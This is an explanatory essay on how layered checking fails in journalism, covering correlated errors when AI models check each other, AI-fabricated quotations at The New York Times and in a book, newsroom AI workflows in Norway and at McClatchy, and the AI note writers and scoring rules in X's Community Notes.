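Checking a statement means comparing it with something that could show it to be false, such as a recording, a public register or a witness. A sign-off is an approval, such as a click in the publishing system, an editor's initials or a sentence telling readers that a journalist has reviewed the text. Some sign-offs follow a check, while others rest on the belief that somebody else made one. For example, the film crew that met the wrong boy in Iraq let the matter drop partly because they trusted Der Spiegel's checkers.

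A real check and a nominal one are hard to tell apart afterwards, since both leave behind an approved article. It helps to ask editors for a detail that only a real check would produce. An editor can tick a box marked "quotation verified" whether or not anyone has verified the quotation. If the box instead asks for the minute of the recording at which the speaker says the words, an editor who has listened can fill it in within seconds, while one who hasn't would have to make up a number.

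Fact-checking software adds its own approval to an article. A green mark beside a sentence may mean that the tool found a document supporting the sentence, or only that it found nothing contradicting it. If an editor then approves the article because of the mark, the article has two approvals, though possibly nobody has opened a source.

### Adding up the layers

Suppose a reporter, an editor and a fact-checker check a draft in turn, and each misses 20 per cent of the errors still in it. After the reporter's check, 20 per cent of the original errors remain. The editor reduces that to 4 per cent, and the fact-checker to 0.8 per cent.

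Now suppose the editor and the fact-checker each accept half of the articles without checking them. Each then lets through every error in the unchecked articles and 20 per cent of the errors in the rest, or 60 per cent on average. The share of errors that reaches print is then 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 7.2 per cent, nine times the earlier share. In general, a layer that checks a share *q* of the articles and misses a share *m* of the errors in those lets through a share 1 − *q*(1 − *m*) of all errors.

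| Who checks (each misses 20% of errors when looking) | Errors that reach print |
|---|---|
| Reporter only | 20% |
| Reporter and editor, who always look | 4% |
| Reporter, editor and fact-checker, who always look | 0.8% |
| All three, but the editor and the fact-checker each look half the time | 7.2% |
| The same, but the editor and the fact-checker skip the same articles | 10.4% |

Two checkers who always look do better than three when two of the three often don't. The last row is probably the most realistic of the careless arrangements, because a busy night affects all the checkers at once.

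A new check can let more errors through if the people already checking look less often because of it. Suppose the reporter and editor who together let through 4 per cent add software that catches half of the errors the reporter leaves before the editor sees them. If the editor still reads everything, 2 per cent get through. If the editor skips every other article, 6 per cent do (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6). The software reduces errors only if the editor still reads more than three-quarters of the articles, and the experiments on over-reliance give some reason to doubt that every editor would.

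These calculations multiply the miss rates, which is correct only if an error that gets past one layer is no more likely than other errors to get past the next. In practice, some errors are harder to catch than others. Suppose each layer misses 5 per cent of the easy errors and 35 per cent of the hard ones, and half of all errors are hard. Each layer still misses 20 per cent on average, but three layers now let through 2.15 per cent of errors instead of 0.8 per cent. At the extreme, all three layers miss the same fifth of the errors, and the second and third add nothing. A newsroom comes close to that extreme if the reporter, the editor and the software all check an invented private scene against the reporter's notes.

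### Models that make the same mistakes

A newsroom can have a second model check the first model's work in seconds and at little cost. The check is less useful the more often the two models make the same mistakes.

In Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, the authors call it false agreement when two checkers both accept the same false claim. Neither objects, so nobody is alerted. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that the two checkers accept, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors (0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they coincide completely), then

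false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Two checkers that each accept 20 per cent of false claims would both accept the same 4 per cent if their errors were unrelated. With the correlation of 0.25 that the researchers measured for the models' written answers, they would both accept the same 8 per cent, twice as many. Adding the second checker would still cut the share of false claims that get through from 20 per cent to 8 per cent.

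Pairing models from different companies may do little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models from five families judge the same claims in five datasets. They read the models' judgements partly from the written answers and partly with probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing across families lowered the correlation between models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models got wrong fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. It ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent across individual pairs, so a newsroom choosing a second model should care more about its accuracy than about who made it. The test did not include the strongest commercial models.

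*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found an extreme case on a public benchmark. Two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22 per cent of the benchmark. More accurate models also tended to agree more in their mistakes, so as models improve, a second model checking the first will have fewer errors to catch but may catch a smaller share of them. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a similar pattern across companies, though from only 46 questions. All four models tested got six of them wrong, and the GPT and Claude models gave their shared wrong answers with high confidence.

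Adding more models to a check doesn't necessarily make it more accurate, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Weaker models in the panel probably also lowered the vote's accuracy. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate by Kohli that nine leading models acting as judges provide about as much independent information as two.

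A newsroom could instead have a person look into every question on which any model in the same panel dissented. Very few errors would escape, because all 15 models were wrong together on only 1.6 per cent of the Colombian questions. But the newsroom would also make a great many needless inquiries, because at least one of the 15 models nearly always dissents.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. The checker judges a claim and its opposite separately, for instance that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. A checker that accepts both must be wrong about one. In their data, the test exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of the errors that pairs of models shared in their written answers, after a correction for the models' habit of answering yes. The test misses a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true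 one, because those answers are consistent.

People share errors too, as the staff of The New Republic did when Stephen Glass's fabricated stories matched what they already believed. But a person can consult sources a model can't, for example by phoning a witness, so there is more reason to expect different mistakes from a human checker than from another company's model.

### Two Norwegian newsrooms

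At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, a model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of roughly 200 new articles a day, and a second model checks the suggestions before any journalist sees them (Trattner, 2026, *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*). Across all the newsrooms that use the system, the second model rejected about one in six attempts in October 2026. A journalist then checks the suggestions that pass, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

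The one-in-six figure measures how often the second model rejects a suggestion, not how many bad suggestions it misses. The arrangement is still sensible even if the two models share many mistakes, because software can easily replace a wrongly rejected headline, and each bad one the second model stops is one fewer for a journalist to catch. The danger is that journalists come to treat the suggestions that reach them as already checked.

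At Bergens Tidende, a regional daily that belongs to the same group, Schibsted Media, reporters together write 15 to 20 stories of their own a day. The newspaper does not currently let AI write these stories, but it does let a model write a short version of the finished story, which the reporter checks and an editor then reads. The development editor, Jan Stian Vold, estimates that the reporter's check takes between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, while writing the short version by hand takes three to five minutes. The editor's reading adds a minute or two. This would save reporters roughly 15 to 90 minutes a day in total, a useful but modest amount.

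Trattner says checking a summary takes little effort because the reporter does it. To judge a summary, one has to know what a correct one would contain. The reporter has made the calls and read the documents, so an omission or a wrong emphasis stands out on one reading. An editor who had never seen the story would have to read all of it first, and a stranger who wanted to be certain would have to repeat some of the reporting. This difference may also explain why office workers complain of losing hours to AI-written documents from colleagues, since the recipient often didn't do the work behind them.

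Vold guesses that about one summary in ten needs a fix, usually for clumsy grammar or a missed point, and "almost never" for a hallucination. As far as the newspaper knows, it has never published a critical mistake in one of these summaries. Johanna Johansson, who works on AI at Schibsted Media, told Trattner that hallucinations are "surprisingly common", but she was talking about AI-generated content in general. Summarizing a text the model has been given is easier than most tasks.

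These are estimates, not timed measurements. Trattner also has declared ties to the people he interviewed. Schibsted Media and Bergens Tidende help to fund the research centre he directs at the University of Bergen, and he is preparing a grant application with Fjell-Ljom, the third newspaper he approached. The newspaper is understandably reassured that it knows of no mistakes, but readers who notice errors seldom report them.

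Other Norwegian accounts are more mixed. Liv Maren Mæhre Vold, who edits Fjell-Ljom, a small paper in Røros, tested AI on hundreds of stories with a colleague. In *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* (2026), she writes that they concluded a good model is not enough and the newsroom has to control the workflow around it. Håvard Wannebo, one of two mentors who have visited 60 newsrooms for the association of local newspapers, told Silvola (2026), in *KI-mentorene har rundet 60 redaksjoner*, that he had seen some egregious cases. He thinks a local paper could lose its hard-earned trust through a single serious AI blunder.

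The check at Bergens Tidende is also limited to the model's mistakes about the story and doesn't catch the reporter's. A reporter who invented an article, as Relotius did, could still approve an accurate summary of it.

### Where the reporters missed it

The American newspaper chain McClatchy uses a design that looks much like the Norwegian one. Its Content Scaling Agent rewrites reporters' stories for different audiences, and the original reporters must review the new versions. *Erroneous AI* (2026), a column in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes a rewritten story that the Sacramento Bee published about sexual assault allegations against Eric Swalwell, who has since resigned from Congress. One sentence mixed up the experiences of different women, and the reporters missed the error when they reviewed the article.

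Someone at the paper later removed the line without printing a correction, apparently against McClatchy's policy. A McClatchy executive replied that the journalists had confirmed before publication that the article was factual, and that an editor changed it because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. Even by that account, the people who knew the material best had approved a sentence that needed changing.

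Reporters who know a story can check an AI version of it easily, but they may still miss errors. Errors are easier to spot in a summary of a few lines than in a full rewrite, where dozens of sentences are nearly the reporter's own and so are easy to skim. The Bee's reporters also had to recheck facts they had already got right, in a version they had not asked for. McClatchy had told its journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts", which gave them less reason to look for changed facts.

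### Der Spiegel's tool

Der Spiegel has a large fact-checking department, but it cannot check everything the company publishes in a day. The Online News Association's *Enhancing Fact-Checking with AI at Der Spiegel* describes an AI tool, still in a trial version at the time, that was meant to help. A fact-checker pastes in an article, and the software extracts the factual statements, such as names, dates, places and specific claims. AI agents then compare each statement with what the underlying model has learned and with web search results. The developers also planned to let the tool search the magazine's own press database. The tool gives each statement a confidence score and flags those with low scores.

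Fact-checkers investigate the flagged statements in depth and handle complex or context-dependent questions themselves. According to the association's case study, human involvement remains crucial because the models can be wrong. The study also raises the issue of data protection, which matters for exclusive and confidential material. Checkers may therefore be unable to safely give the software the documents behind a sensitive story.

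A human checker who used to go through a long magazine article line by line may skip lines with high scores. A statement that wrongly received a high score would then get less scrutiny than before. Confidence based on the model's own memory is also a weak check on a sentence that a similar model wrote, because both models may make the same mistake.

The tool also leaves to people the job of phoning someone who was present at a private event.

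### An invented quotation in The New York Times

On 14 April 2026 The New York Times reported that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, had secured a majority. The article attributed a remark to Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, that he had never made. According to the article, he said in a March speech that members of his party who had joined Carney's Liberals should resign and stand again "if these turncoats have any shred of integrity left."

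The writer was the newspaper's Canada bureau chief. The Times explained what happened in a statement to The Walrus, a Canadian magazine, as reported in Cyca (2026), *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*. The reporter had used an AI tool to find Poilievre's latest public remarks. The tool returned links to a video of a speech, along with what looked like quotations from it. The remark in the article was actually an AI-generated summary of Poilievre's comments, presented as a transcript.

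The reporter could have opened the link, played the video and listened for the words, but nobody seems to have done so before publication. The Times's rules require editors to review anything produced with generative AI, but an editor reading the finished article would have seen a plausible quotation from a party leader, attributed to a particular month. The quotation ran on page A7 of the print edition, according to *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*.

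A reader called Iris did the missing check the next day. She replied to the reporter's post on the social network Bluesky that she had looked up Poilievre's March speeches and could not find the remark. The Times corrected the article on 1 May, 16 days later, and told The Walrus that the reporter was not a regular user of Bluesky. The replacement came from an April speech in which Poilievre said that constituents should be able to petition to remove members who switch parties. According to the editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduces, he did not call anyone a turncoat in that speech.

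The editors wrote in the note that the reporter should have verified the tool's output. That is fair, but it doesn't explain why a second and perhaps a third reader missed the problem. Editors take quotation marks in a draft to mean that the writer has a source for those exact words, and they rarely ask to see it. A language model can produce quotation marks without a source, so they no longer guarantee that one exists.

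The complaint also went to the person who had made the mistake, through a channel they seldom read. After the Relotius affair, Der Spiegel's commission had recommended that writers never investigate complaints about their own work. If the reader's question had reached a corrections desk on 15 April, the newspaper might have dealt with it in a day instead of more than two weeks.

On 12 May the Times reminded its freelancers that they must not submit anything that generative AI had produced, modified or enhanced. Pugliese prints the text in *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I*. The newspaper told CJR that the message had nothing to do with recent events, and a memo to freelancers would have been an odd response to them, since the bureau chief was on the staff. A ban on AI may mean that writers submit fewer invented quotations, but it does not help editors recognise them.

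Ars Technica, a technology website, withdrew an article after one of its two writers used ChatGPT's paraphrase of a blog post as a direct quotation. He told readers that he had been ill and rushing to finish, 404 Media reported. Long experience evidently doesn't prevent such errors when writers don't check the source. Vandermeersch, a veteran editor at the newspaper group Mediahuis, published AI-generated or otherwise fabricated quotations in 15 of 53 posts on his newsletter, according to CJR. He attributed quotations to eight people from a project about the future of journalism, but none of them had appeared in it.

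A public quotation is about the easiest thing to check. An editor can use ordinary text search to find the exact words in the transcript of the speech, without any judgement by a model, but needs to get the transcript or recording from a source other than the AI tool's answer.

### Five rounds of editing

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects truth, came out in May 2026. Five days later Ben Mullin, a media reporter at The New York Times, asked him for the source of a quotation from an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the American military's research agency. Two days after that, the Times reported on its front page that the book contained quotations made up by AI. The Times had published its own correction less than three weeks earlier.

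Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth* had gone through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026), he says that editors and proofreaders asked questions and challenged citations throughout. Yet 26 quotations did not hold up, including one falsely attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher.

If five rounds had each independently missed a fifth of the bad quotations, only about one in 3,000 would have survived. For 26 to remain, the manuscript would have had to start with some 81,000. It didn't, so either most rounds never compared the quotations with their sources or all of them missed the same ones. Thousands of tracked changes show that people worked hard on the prose, but not that anybody looked up a quotation.

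By Rosenbaum's account, editors caught the obvious errors, such as dead links and false document numbers, but missed some that read smoothly. A fluent false quotation looks like a true one, so editors cannot catch it by appearance alone. He had used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, and disclosed this in the acknowledgments. He believes that some quotations changed while he was using AI in the editing. If so, even a careful check at the start would have missed those changes. Quotations need to be checked again after any software has rewritten the paragraphs around them.

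He is defending his own book, though he accepts responsibility for the errors. He also describes the corrections, which included texting Swisher to confirm the corrected quotation. Checking all of the book's more than 400 citations with similar care, at ten minutes each, would take about 67 hours, or less than two working weeks. The editing had taken 15 months.

### What fact-checkers keep for themselves

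Professional fact-checkers have set their own limits on using AI. Between May and September 2025, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts interviewed 29 fact-checkers from 28 organisations working in 41 countries for *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI* (2026). Some of the organisations only ask a chatbot questions, while others have built in-house systems or offer the public their own chatbot.

*Fact-checking at a crossroads*, the companion paper by Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026), reports that participants use AI mostly for preparatory tasks. It transcribes recordings, summarises documents, gathers evidence and finds earlier fact-checks of the same claim. Participants refuse to let it decide the verdict. "AI alone should not decide what is true or false," one said, and others widely agreed that a person must review the result. Many also objected to AI publishing corrections on social platforms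 without human oversight.

Their reasons come from using the tools, which had given participants invented sources and citations, answers that varied from one attempt to the next, and claims they could not trace to an origin. The tools also worked less well in some languages. One participant complained that platforms develop their AI in one part of the world and use it everywhere, so it misinterprets questions when it lacks the context. Some of these complaints are probably out of date, since the interviews took place more than a year ago and models have improved a lot, but a verdict that nobody can trace to its evidence would be a problem however good the model was.

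Preparing evidence is harder to separate from deciding on it than it sounds. If a model gathers ten documents and leaves out the one that contradicts them, the person who weighs the evidence will reach the wrong verdict without realising it. The Times reporter had also kept the decision about what to print, and had used AI only to find what Poilievre had said. Finding and summarising are among the tasks that the fact-checkers are most willing to delegate, but this is safe only if somebody opens the sources the software found and sometimes looks for ones it missed.

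## When agreement among raters stands in for truth

On X, AI now writes many of the corrections, but people still decide which ones the public sees. Professional fact-checkers want a similar division of labour, but a fact-checker reviewing an AI's draft decides whether it is true, while a Community Notes rater on X decides whether a note is helpful. X's software then selects the notes to show by looking for ones rated helpful by people who usually disagree with each other.

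### How the software scores a note

If X just counted votes, the larger political camp could publish any note it liked. X's scoring software therefore tries to separate the support a note gets because of its politics from the support it gets from everyone. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, calls this technique matrix factorisation, which means finding hidden patterns in a large table of ratings.

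Count a "helpful" rating as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The software predicts each rating as

predicted rating = *μ* + *r* + *n* + *x* × *y*

Here *μ* is the average of all ratings, *r* is how generous this rater usually is, and *n* is how much the note appeals to raters in general. The rater's and the note's positions on an axis of disagreement are *x* and *y*. If both are on the same side, their product is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The software infers the axis from which raters have agreed with each other before, and in American politics it roughly separates left from right. The software picks the values that best fit the actual ratings, and X makes a note public if *n* is high enough. The threshold is 0.40 in the basic version of the system.

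Suppose raters fall into two camps, one at *x* = 1 and the other at *x* = −1. Every rater has average generosity (*r* = 0), and *μ* is 0.3. One note corrects a rumour about rigged vote counting, and another points out that a photograph of a shark is fake. Each note gets 100 ratings.

| | Vote-counting note | Shark note |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from the camp at 1 | 90, of which 81 helpful | 50, of which 40 helpful |
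| Ratings from the camp at −1 | 10, of which 1 helpful | 50, of which 40 helpful |
| All helpful ratings | 82 | 80 |
| General appeal, *n* | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Position, *y* | 0.4 | 0 |
| Result | Not shown | Shown |

The vote-counting note would win a simple vote, but 90 per cent of one camp supports it and 10 per cent of the other. Only *n* = 0.2 and *y* = 0.4 give both figures (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.9, and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.1), so the software attributes most of the note's success to its politics.

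A note can also fail without anyone objecting to it. Suppose only the 90 raters at 1 had seen the vote-counting note. From their ratings, the software can tell that *n* and *y* add up to 0.6 but not how to divide the sum. It chooses a split by penalizing large values, and in the published model the penalty is five times as heavy for *n* as for *y*. The split with the smallest penalty is *n* = 0.1 and *y* = 0.5, so the note stays hidden until people from the other camp rate it and like it.

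X has since added further models and filters. One holds back notes whose early ratings are sharply polarised, even if dozens of people have rated them and most approved. Such a note keeps the status "needs more ratings", the same as a note that hardly anyone has looked at. The R Street Institute found that about four in five human-written notes had that status between September 2025 and March 2026.

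### Helpful and true

Agreement across camps is evidence that a note is accurate, because a false note will usually annoy people on one side, who then have a motive to look for the flaw. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), Miller, Baxter and colleagues, from the X team that runs the system, cite a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues. It found that 97 per cent of the notes examined on Covid-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. The study was published before X admitted AI writers, and it covered one subject on which good evidence is easy to find.

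A false note could still pass if both camps share the mistake, or if nobody opens the links. The person or program writing a note checks the claim independently, but raters mostly compare the note with sources the writer chose. The R Street Institute allowed a minute and a half per rating in its cost estimates, enough time to read a note and glance at a source but not to look for evidence against the note.

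Raters do stop some false notes. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes one AI note that said Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021 and another that called him a private citizen while he was in office. Raters kept both from appearing, but few errors are that easy to spot. An AI account named Zesty Walnut Grackle wrote the proposed note that misdated MSNBC's protest footage to 2017. Contributors can see proposed notes before raters reach a verdict, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post, since deleted, on a screenshot of this one.

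A "not helpful" rating is equally weak evidence that a note is false. When raters rejected AI notes, their most common reason was that the post didn't need one. They gave this reason in 50.6 per cent of such ratings, compared with 42.4 per cent for human notes. The R Street Institute gives examples of notes that were accurate but irrelevant, including one that explained where a meme character came from under a post that was only making a joke.

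### How an AI account earns the right to publish

X admitted the first AI note writer on 2 September 2025. To set one up, a developer needs an X account that does not already belong to a contributor and has a verified email address and phone number. The account starts by writing notes that contributors do not rate, and X's software examines the latest 50 in three ways, as Miller and colleagues describe.

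- At least 95 per cent of the notes must contain links that work.
- A classifier must clear at least 98 per cent of harassment and abuse.
- A model called ClaimOpinion, trained on past ratings, scores each note on whether it addresses the post's claim and keeps opinion out. At least 30 per cent must score above the bottom fifth of notes that raters found helpful, and no more than 30 per cent may score below the bottom twentieth.

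None of these checks shows whether a note is true. A working link can lead to a page that doesn't support the note. The ClaimOpinion bar is also low, since an account can pass even if 35 of its 50 notes score worse than four-fifths of helpful notes. Of 65 accounts that had started the process, 32 published a note for rating. Only five failed on ClaimOpinion, and most of the others that dropped out either never wrote 50 notes or passed but published nothing.

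After that, an account's daily allowance depends on its results:

hit rate = (helpful − not helpful) / (helpful + not helpful + undecided)

The calculation uses recent notes. Its main version leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, to avoid penalizing writers for choosing posts that few people see.

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
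| 20% or more | 500 |

A new AI account may publish ten notes a day until it has written 20. If raters reject eight of its last ten notes that got a verdict, the limit drops to two a day. These rules are much stricter than those for people. Among human notes with at least ten ratings or a verdict, raters find 10.4 per cent helpful and 9.0 per cent not helpful. The hit rate, which is the difference between the two, is 1.4 per cent. An AI account with that record could publish about five notes a day.

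The quota gives AI writers a reason to avoid contested subjects. Suppose an account has written 100 notes with a hit rate of 20 per cent and may therefore publish 500 a day. It then writes 50 accurate notes on election rumours, and the camps agree on just one. Its hit rate falls to 14 per cent (21 out of 150) and its allowance to 170. Ratings come from volunteers and are scarce, which is a fair reason for the rule. More than half of undecided notes have fewer than the ten ratings that a note in effect needs to become public.

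X also controls which posts AI writers see. It gives them four feeds of posts that users have questioned, either by requesting a note or in other ways, such as asking Grok whether a post is true. False posts that nobody questions are left out. The smallest feed has about 430 posts a day that several users have explicitly asked about, and half are more than ten hours old when they arrive. The largest, where one user's doubt is enough for inclusion, has about 24,400 a day, and a tenth arrive within nine minutes of publication. Only accounts whose helpful notes outnumber their unhelpful ones by at least 100 over the past 90 days can read the largest feed.

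### The Community Writer

X's own team runs the largest AI note writer, called the Community Writer, and has published its code. It uses the same public route as outside developers and must meet the same limits. Its accounts follow these steps for each post.

The program first estimates whether any note on a post is likely to become public, based on the post's text, its author and how many people have seen, liked or shared it. It drops posts where this is unlikely, except in the smallest feed.

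Two versions of Grok then research the remaining posts separately, searching the web and X and analyzing images and video. One is the general model, Grok 4.20, working from detailed instructions, and the other, CN Grok, has had extra training on Community Notes data on what raters like. Each can write nothing if the post isn't misleading or good sources are missing. Otherwise each writes up to three drafts, and ClaimOpinion picks the best.

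The draft then goes through three filters. The first uses another specially trained Grok to predict whether raters will find the draft helpful. The second compares the draft with the 100 latest notes that succeeded and the 100 latest that raters rejected or the program withdrew. The third examines screenshots of the post and of every linked page. If a note claims that a picture comes from an older event, the source has to show that exact picture.

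If a note hasn't become public one hour after the program submits it, the program may write a better version, and it may do so again after three hours. Once the note has three ratings, the program also checks the ratings every minute to see whether the note still has a good chance of becoming public. If not, it deletes the note to save raters' time.

The table follows the posts from the largest feed through these steps between 2 and 29 June 2026.

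| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| Appeared in the feed | 682,889 |
| Judged worth a note | 116,649 |
| Got a draft | 76,787 |
| Got a published proposal | 8,981 |
| Got a helpful note | 946 |

Only about one post in 720 received a public note. Many of the posts were probably true, or jokes, so most of this filtering is sensible. But the program that picks posts discarded nearly a quarter of those in the largest feed that people later corrected successfully. Miller and colleagues found that, of all the posts on which human writers won a helpful note, 73.4 per cent had appeared in that feed and the program kept 55.8 per cent of the total.

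Nearly every component of the program predicts what raters will approve of. The screenshot filter comes closest to a test of truth, and the writers are told to be accurate, but the program chooses posts, selects drafts and deletes notes according to the ratings it expects. Early raters in one camp would warmly support the vote-counting note and those in the other would be hostile to it, so the program would probably delete it within minutes, before anyone who might have changed the balance had seen it. For a note about a shark, predicted approval will nearly always coincide with truth.

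### AI notes against human notes

The R Street Institute used X's public data to compare every note that AI accounts and people wrote between September 2025 and 23 March 2026.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 31,464 | 392,451 |
| Reached a verdict | 6,391 | 51,248 |
| Found helpful and shown | 5,673 | 35,118 |
| Shown, as a share of all notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Helpful, as a share of verdicts | 88.8% | 68.5% |
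| Ratings used per helpful note | 304 | 908 |

AI notes did better on every subject the institute looked at, including politics, where 15.8 per cent of them became public, compared with 5.7 per cent of human notes. Raters praised AI notes more often for addressing the claim directly and citing good sources, and criticised them less often for opinion or bias. Every AI note had a link, often to a news agency or a professional fact-check, while one in eight human notes had none.

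Some of the gap comes from the rules. AI accounts can write notes only on posts they classify as misleading, but people attach 17.6 per cent of their notes to posts they consider accurate, and X doesn't show those notes. Excluding those notes, the human share would be about 10.9 per cent. AI writers also work from feeds of posts that somebody has already doubted, while people can write about any post and spend much of their effort on cryptocurrency scams. Miller and colleagues cite a fairer test by Li and Bakker, who ran their own AI writer. After adjusting for how many people rated each note, they found that its notes did better than the human average, though it was slower than people.

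The 88.8 per cent figure calls for more caution than the 18.0 per cent figure. It covers only the fifth of AI notes that got a verdict, and raters choose which notes to rate. It also excludes notes withdrawn before a verdict, and the Community Writer now deletes its weak notes early. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that this lowers its rejection rate, so a high success rate among notes with verdicts will mean less in future. The R Street Institute nevertheless used each writer's past success rate to project that 7,040 AI notes awaiting ratings would yield 6,193 more public corrections if people rated them. That projection assumes the notes raters skipped are as good as those they chose to rate.

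In an earlier comparison, which CJR reported in November 2025, people found rated AI notes helpful about as often as rated human ones. AI writers had then been active for only two months, and the accounts varied a great deal in quality. Quality still varied in the later study, where two of the 24 accounts succeeded in fewer than half of their verdicts.

All of these figures measure approval. Nobody in these studies graded a sample of public AI notes for accuracy, as Allen and colleagues did for notes on vaccines. Until someone does, it is sensible to assume that AI notes are probably about as accurate as human notes, since the same raters approve both and the AI notes cite more sources.

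### Extra notes or replaced writers

Miller and colleagues report that by June 2026 the Community Writer alone wrote 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those that became public, though its notes received only 22 per cent of contributors' ratings. Of the posts with a public note, 42 per cent had only AI notes, 30 per cent had only human notes, and the rest had both. The researchers conclude that AI adds to human work. They think people who saw an AI note on the posts with only AI notes felt no need to propose another.

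The same figures would appear if AI had written notes before people could write their own. When the Community Writer and someone else both wrote about a post, the Community Writer's note came first 60 per cent of the time, excluding notes it deleted. Someone who planned to correct a post and found a decent note already there would have had no reason to write another. If people would have corrected none of the AI-only posts themselves, AI raised coverage by 72 per cent. If they would have corrected half, about 79 of every 100 posts with a public note would have had one without AI, and AI raised coverage by 27 per cent.

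X also reports that the number of notes becoming public each day rose by 86 per cent between the four weeks to 1 September 2025, just before the first AI writer arrived, and the four weeks to 20 September 2026. Miller and colleagues credit AI writers with supporting this growth, but the figure counts human and AI notes together. For every 100 notes that became public each day before, 186 do now. If the Community Writer's share was still 52 per cent in September, it wrote about 97 of those 186 and everyone else wrote about 89. Other AI accounts wrote some of the 89, so people must have written fewer than that, compared with 100 before.

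The R Street Institute found no such decline in the number of notes people proposed, which stayed between about 54,000 and 70,000 a month throughout its study. The study ended in March, when AI wrote about an eighth of the month's notes. People may have begun to write fewer notes since then, or they may propose as many as before but see fewer succeed because an AI note has already served the purpose. X could find out by hiding a random tenth of posts from AI writers for a month and counting how many of those posts people correct. The evidence so far suggests that AI has added many notes and displaced some human ones.

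Extra speed helps too, because a correction does the most good while a post is still spreading. Slaughter and colleagues, whose work the X team cites, found that reposts fell by 46 per cent once a note appeared. But writing notes faster removes only part of the delay. In the R Street Institute's data, half of all verdicts came more than about six hours after a person or program wrote the note, and a tenth took nearly two days.

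### Who writes the notes now

Eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10 per cent of the notes the public saw each day in the autumn of 2025, according to CJR. Indicator reported that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 per cent of published notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Most human contributors write little. The R Street Institute counted 1.4 million enrolled participants but found only one human account that wrote more than 1,000 notes in seven months, while seven AI accounts each wrote more than 2,000. Miller and colleagues found that 3.5 per cent of the people writing in June met the standard for "top writers", which requires a lifetime hit rate of only 4 per cent and ten more helpful notes than unhelpful ones.

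In May, Indicator described the new writers as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. The R Street Institute also thought that small operators, often individuals, ran the most productive accounts, and argued from this that American states should not burden them with AI rules. X's own paper shows that X was the dominant operator by June. In October, Renée DiResta, who has researched election rumours for several election cycles, reported that X ran the six AI accounts that dominated Community Notes (DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*).

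This is not hollowing out in the strict sense, because the Community Writer looks up evidence that a post's author did not supply, and people outside the company still decide what appears. X also publishes the program's code and the data on notes and ratings, which is how outsiders could discover the concentration. But the company has taken on most of the work other than rating. It chooses the posts that AI writers see, sets their quotas, trains the model that judges their drafts and writes about half of the public notes, which readers would lose at once if the company switched off its program.

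An AI writer's blind spots also matter more when it writes so many notes. Grok models research the drafts and help to filter them, and models from the same family are likely to miss the same things. Raters can reject bad notes, but they cannot fill these gaps because they only rate notes that have been written. People still cover much that AI leaves out, and Miller and colleagues find that they do best on subjects that change quickly or need nuance.

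### An election bot

DiResta built her own AI note writer for the November 2026 midterm elections. It monitors requests about American elections, searches for evidence and drafts corrections. Several models sort the posts and check one another's work, and DiResta approves each note before it goes to the raters.

She divides election falsehoods into two kinds. Some concern rules, such as when polling places close or which identification voters need, and official websites can settle them. The rest are rumours about something that has supposedly just happened, such as a video of a ballot worker doing something strange. These rumours repeat the same stories at every election, with a different town and culprit.

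The bot had trouble reaching official evidence. Every note needs a link, but state and local government websites often block automated visitors. Officials sometimes answer a rumour on Facebook or X, where a person could read the reply but the bot often can't, though X would let it read posts for a fee. The bot then has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker publishes the same facts somewhere it can open, perhaps hours after an official stated them. For a new rumour there may be nothing to find, because someone who knows the place has to discover what happened, and on election day the officials who could do that are busy running the election. Some rumours also turn out to be true, so the bot can't assume that a familiar story is false.

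The other obstacle is that a note may be written but never shown. In June 2026 a rumour spread on X that Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. An influencer had taken screenshots of the Associated Press website while it was updating its totals, and Elon Musk helped spread the allegations. The governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed them. DiResta recounts in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that people and AI accounts proposed about fifty notes, but none appeared.

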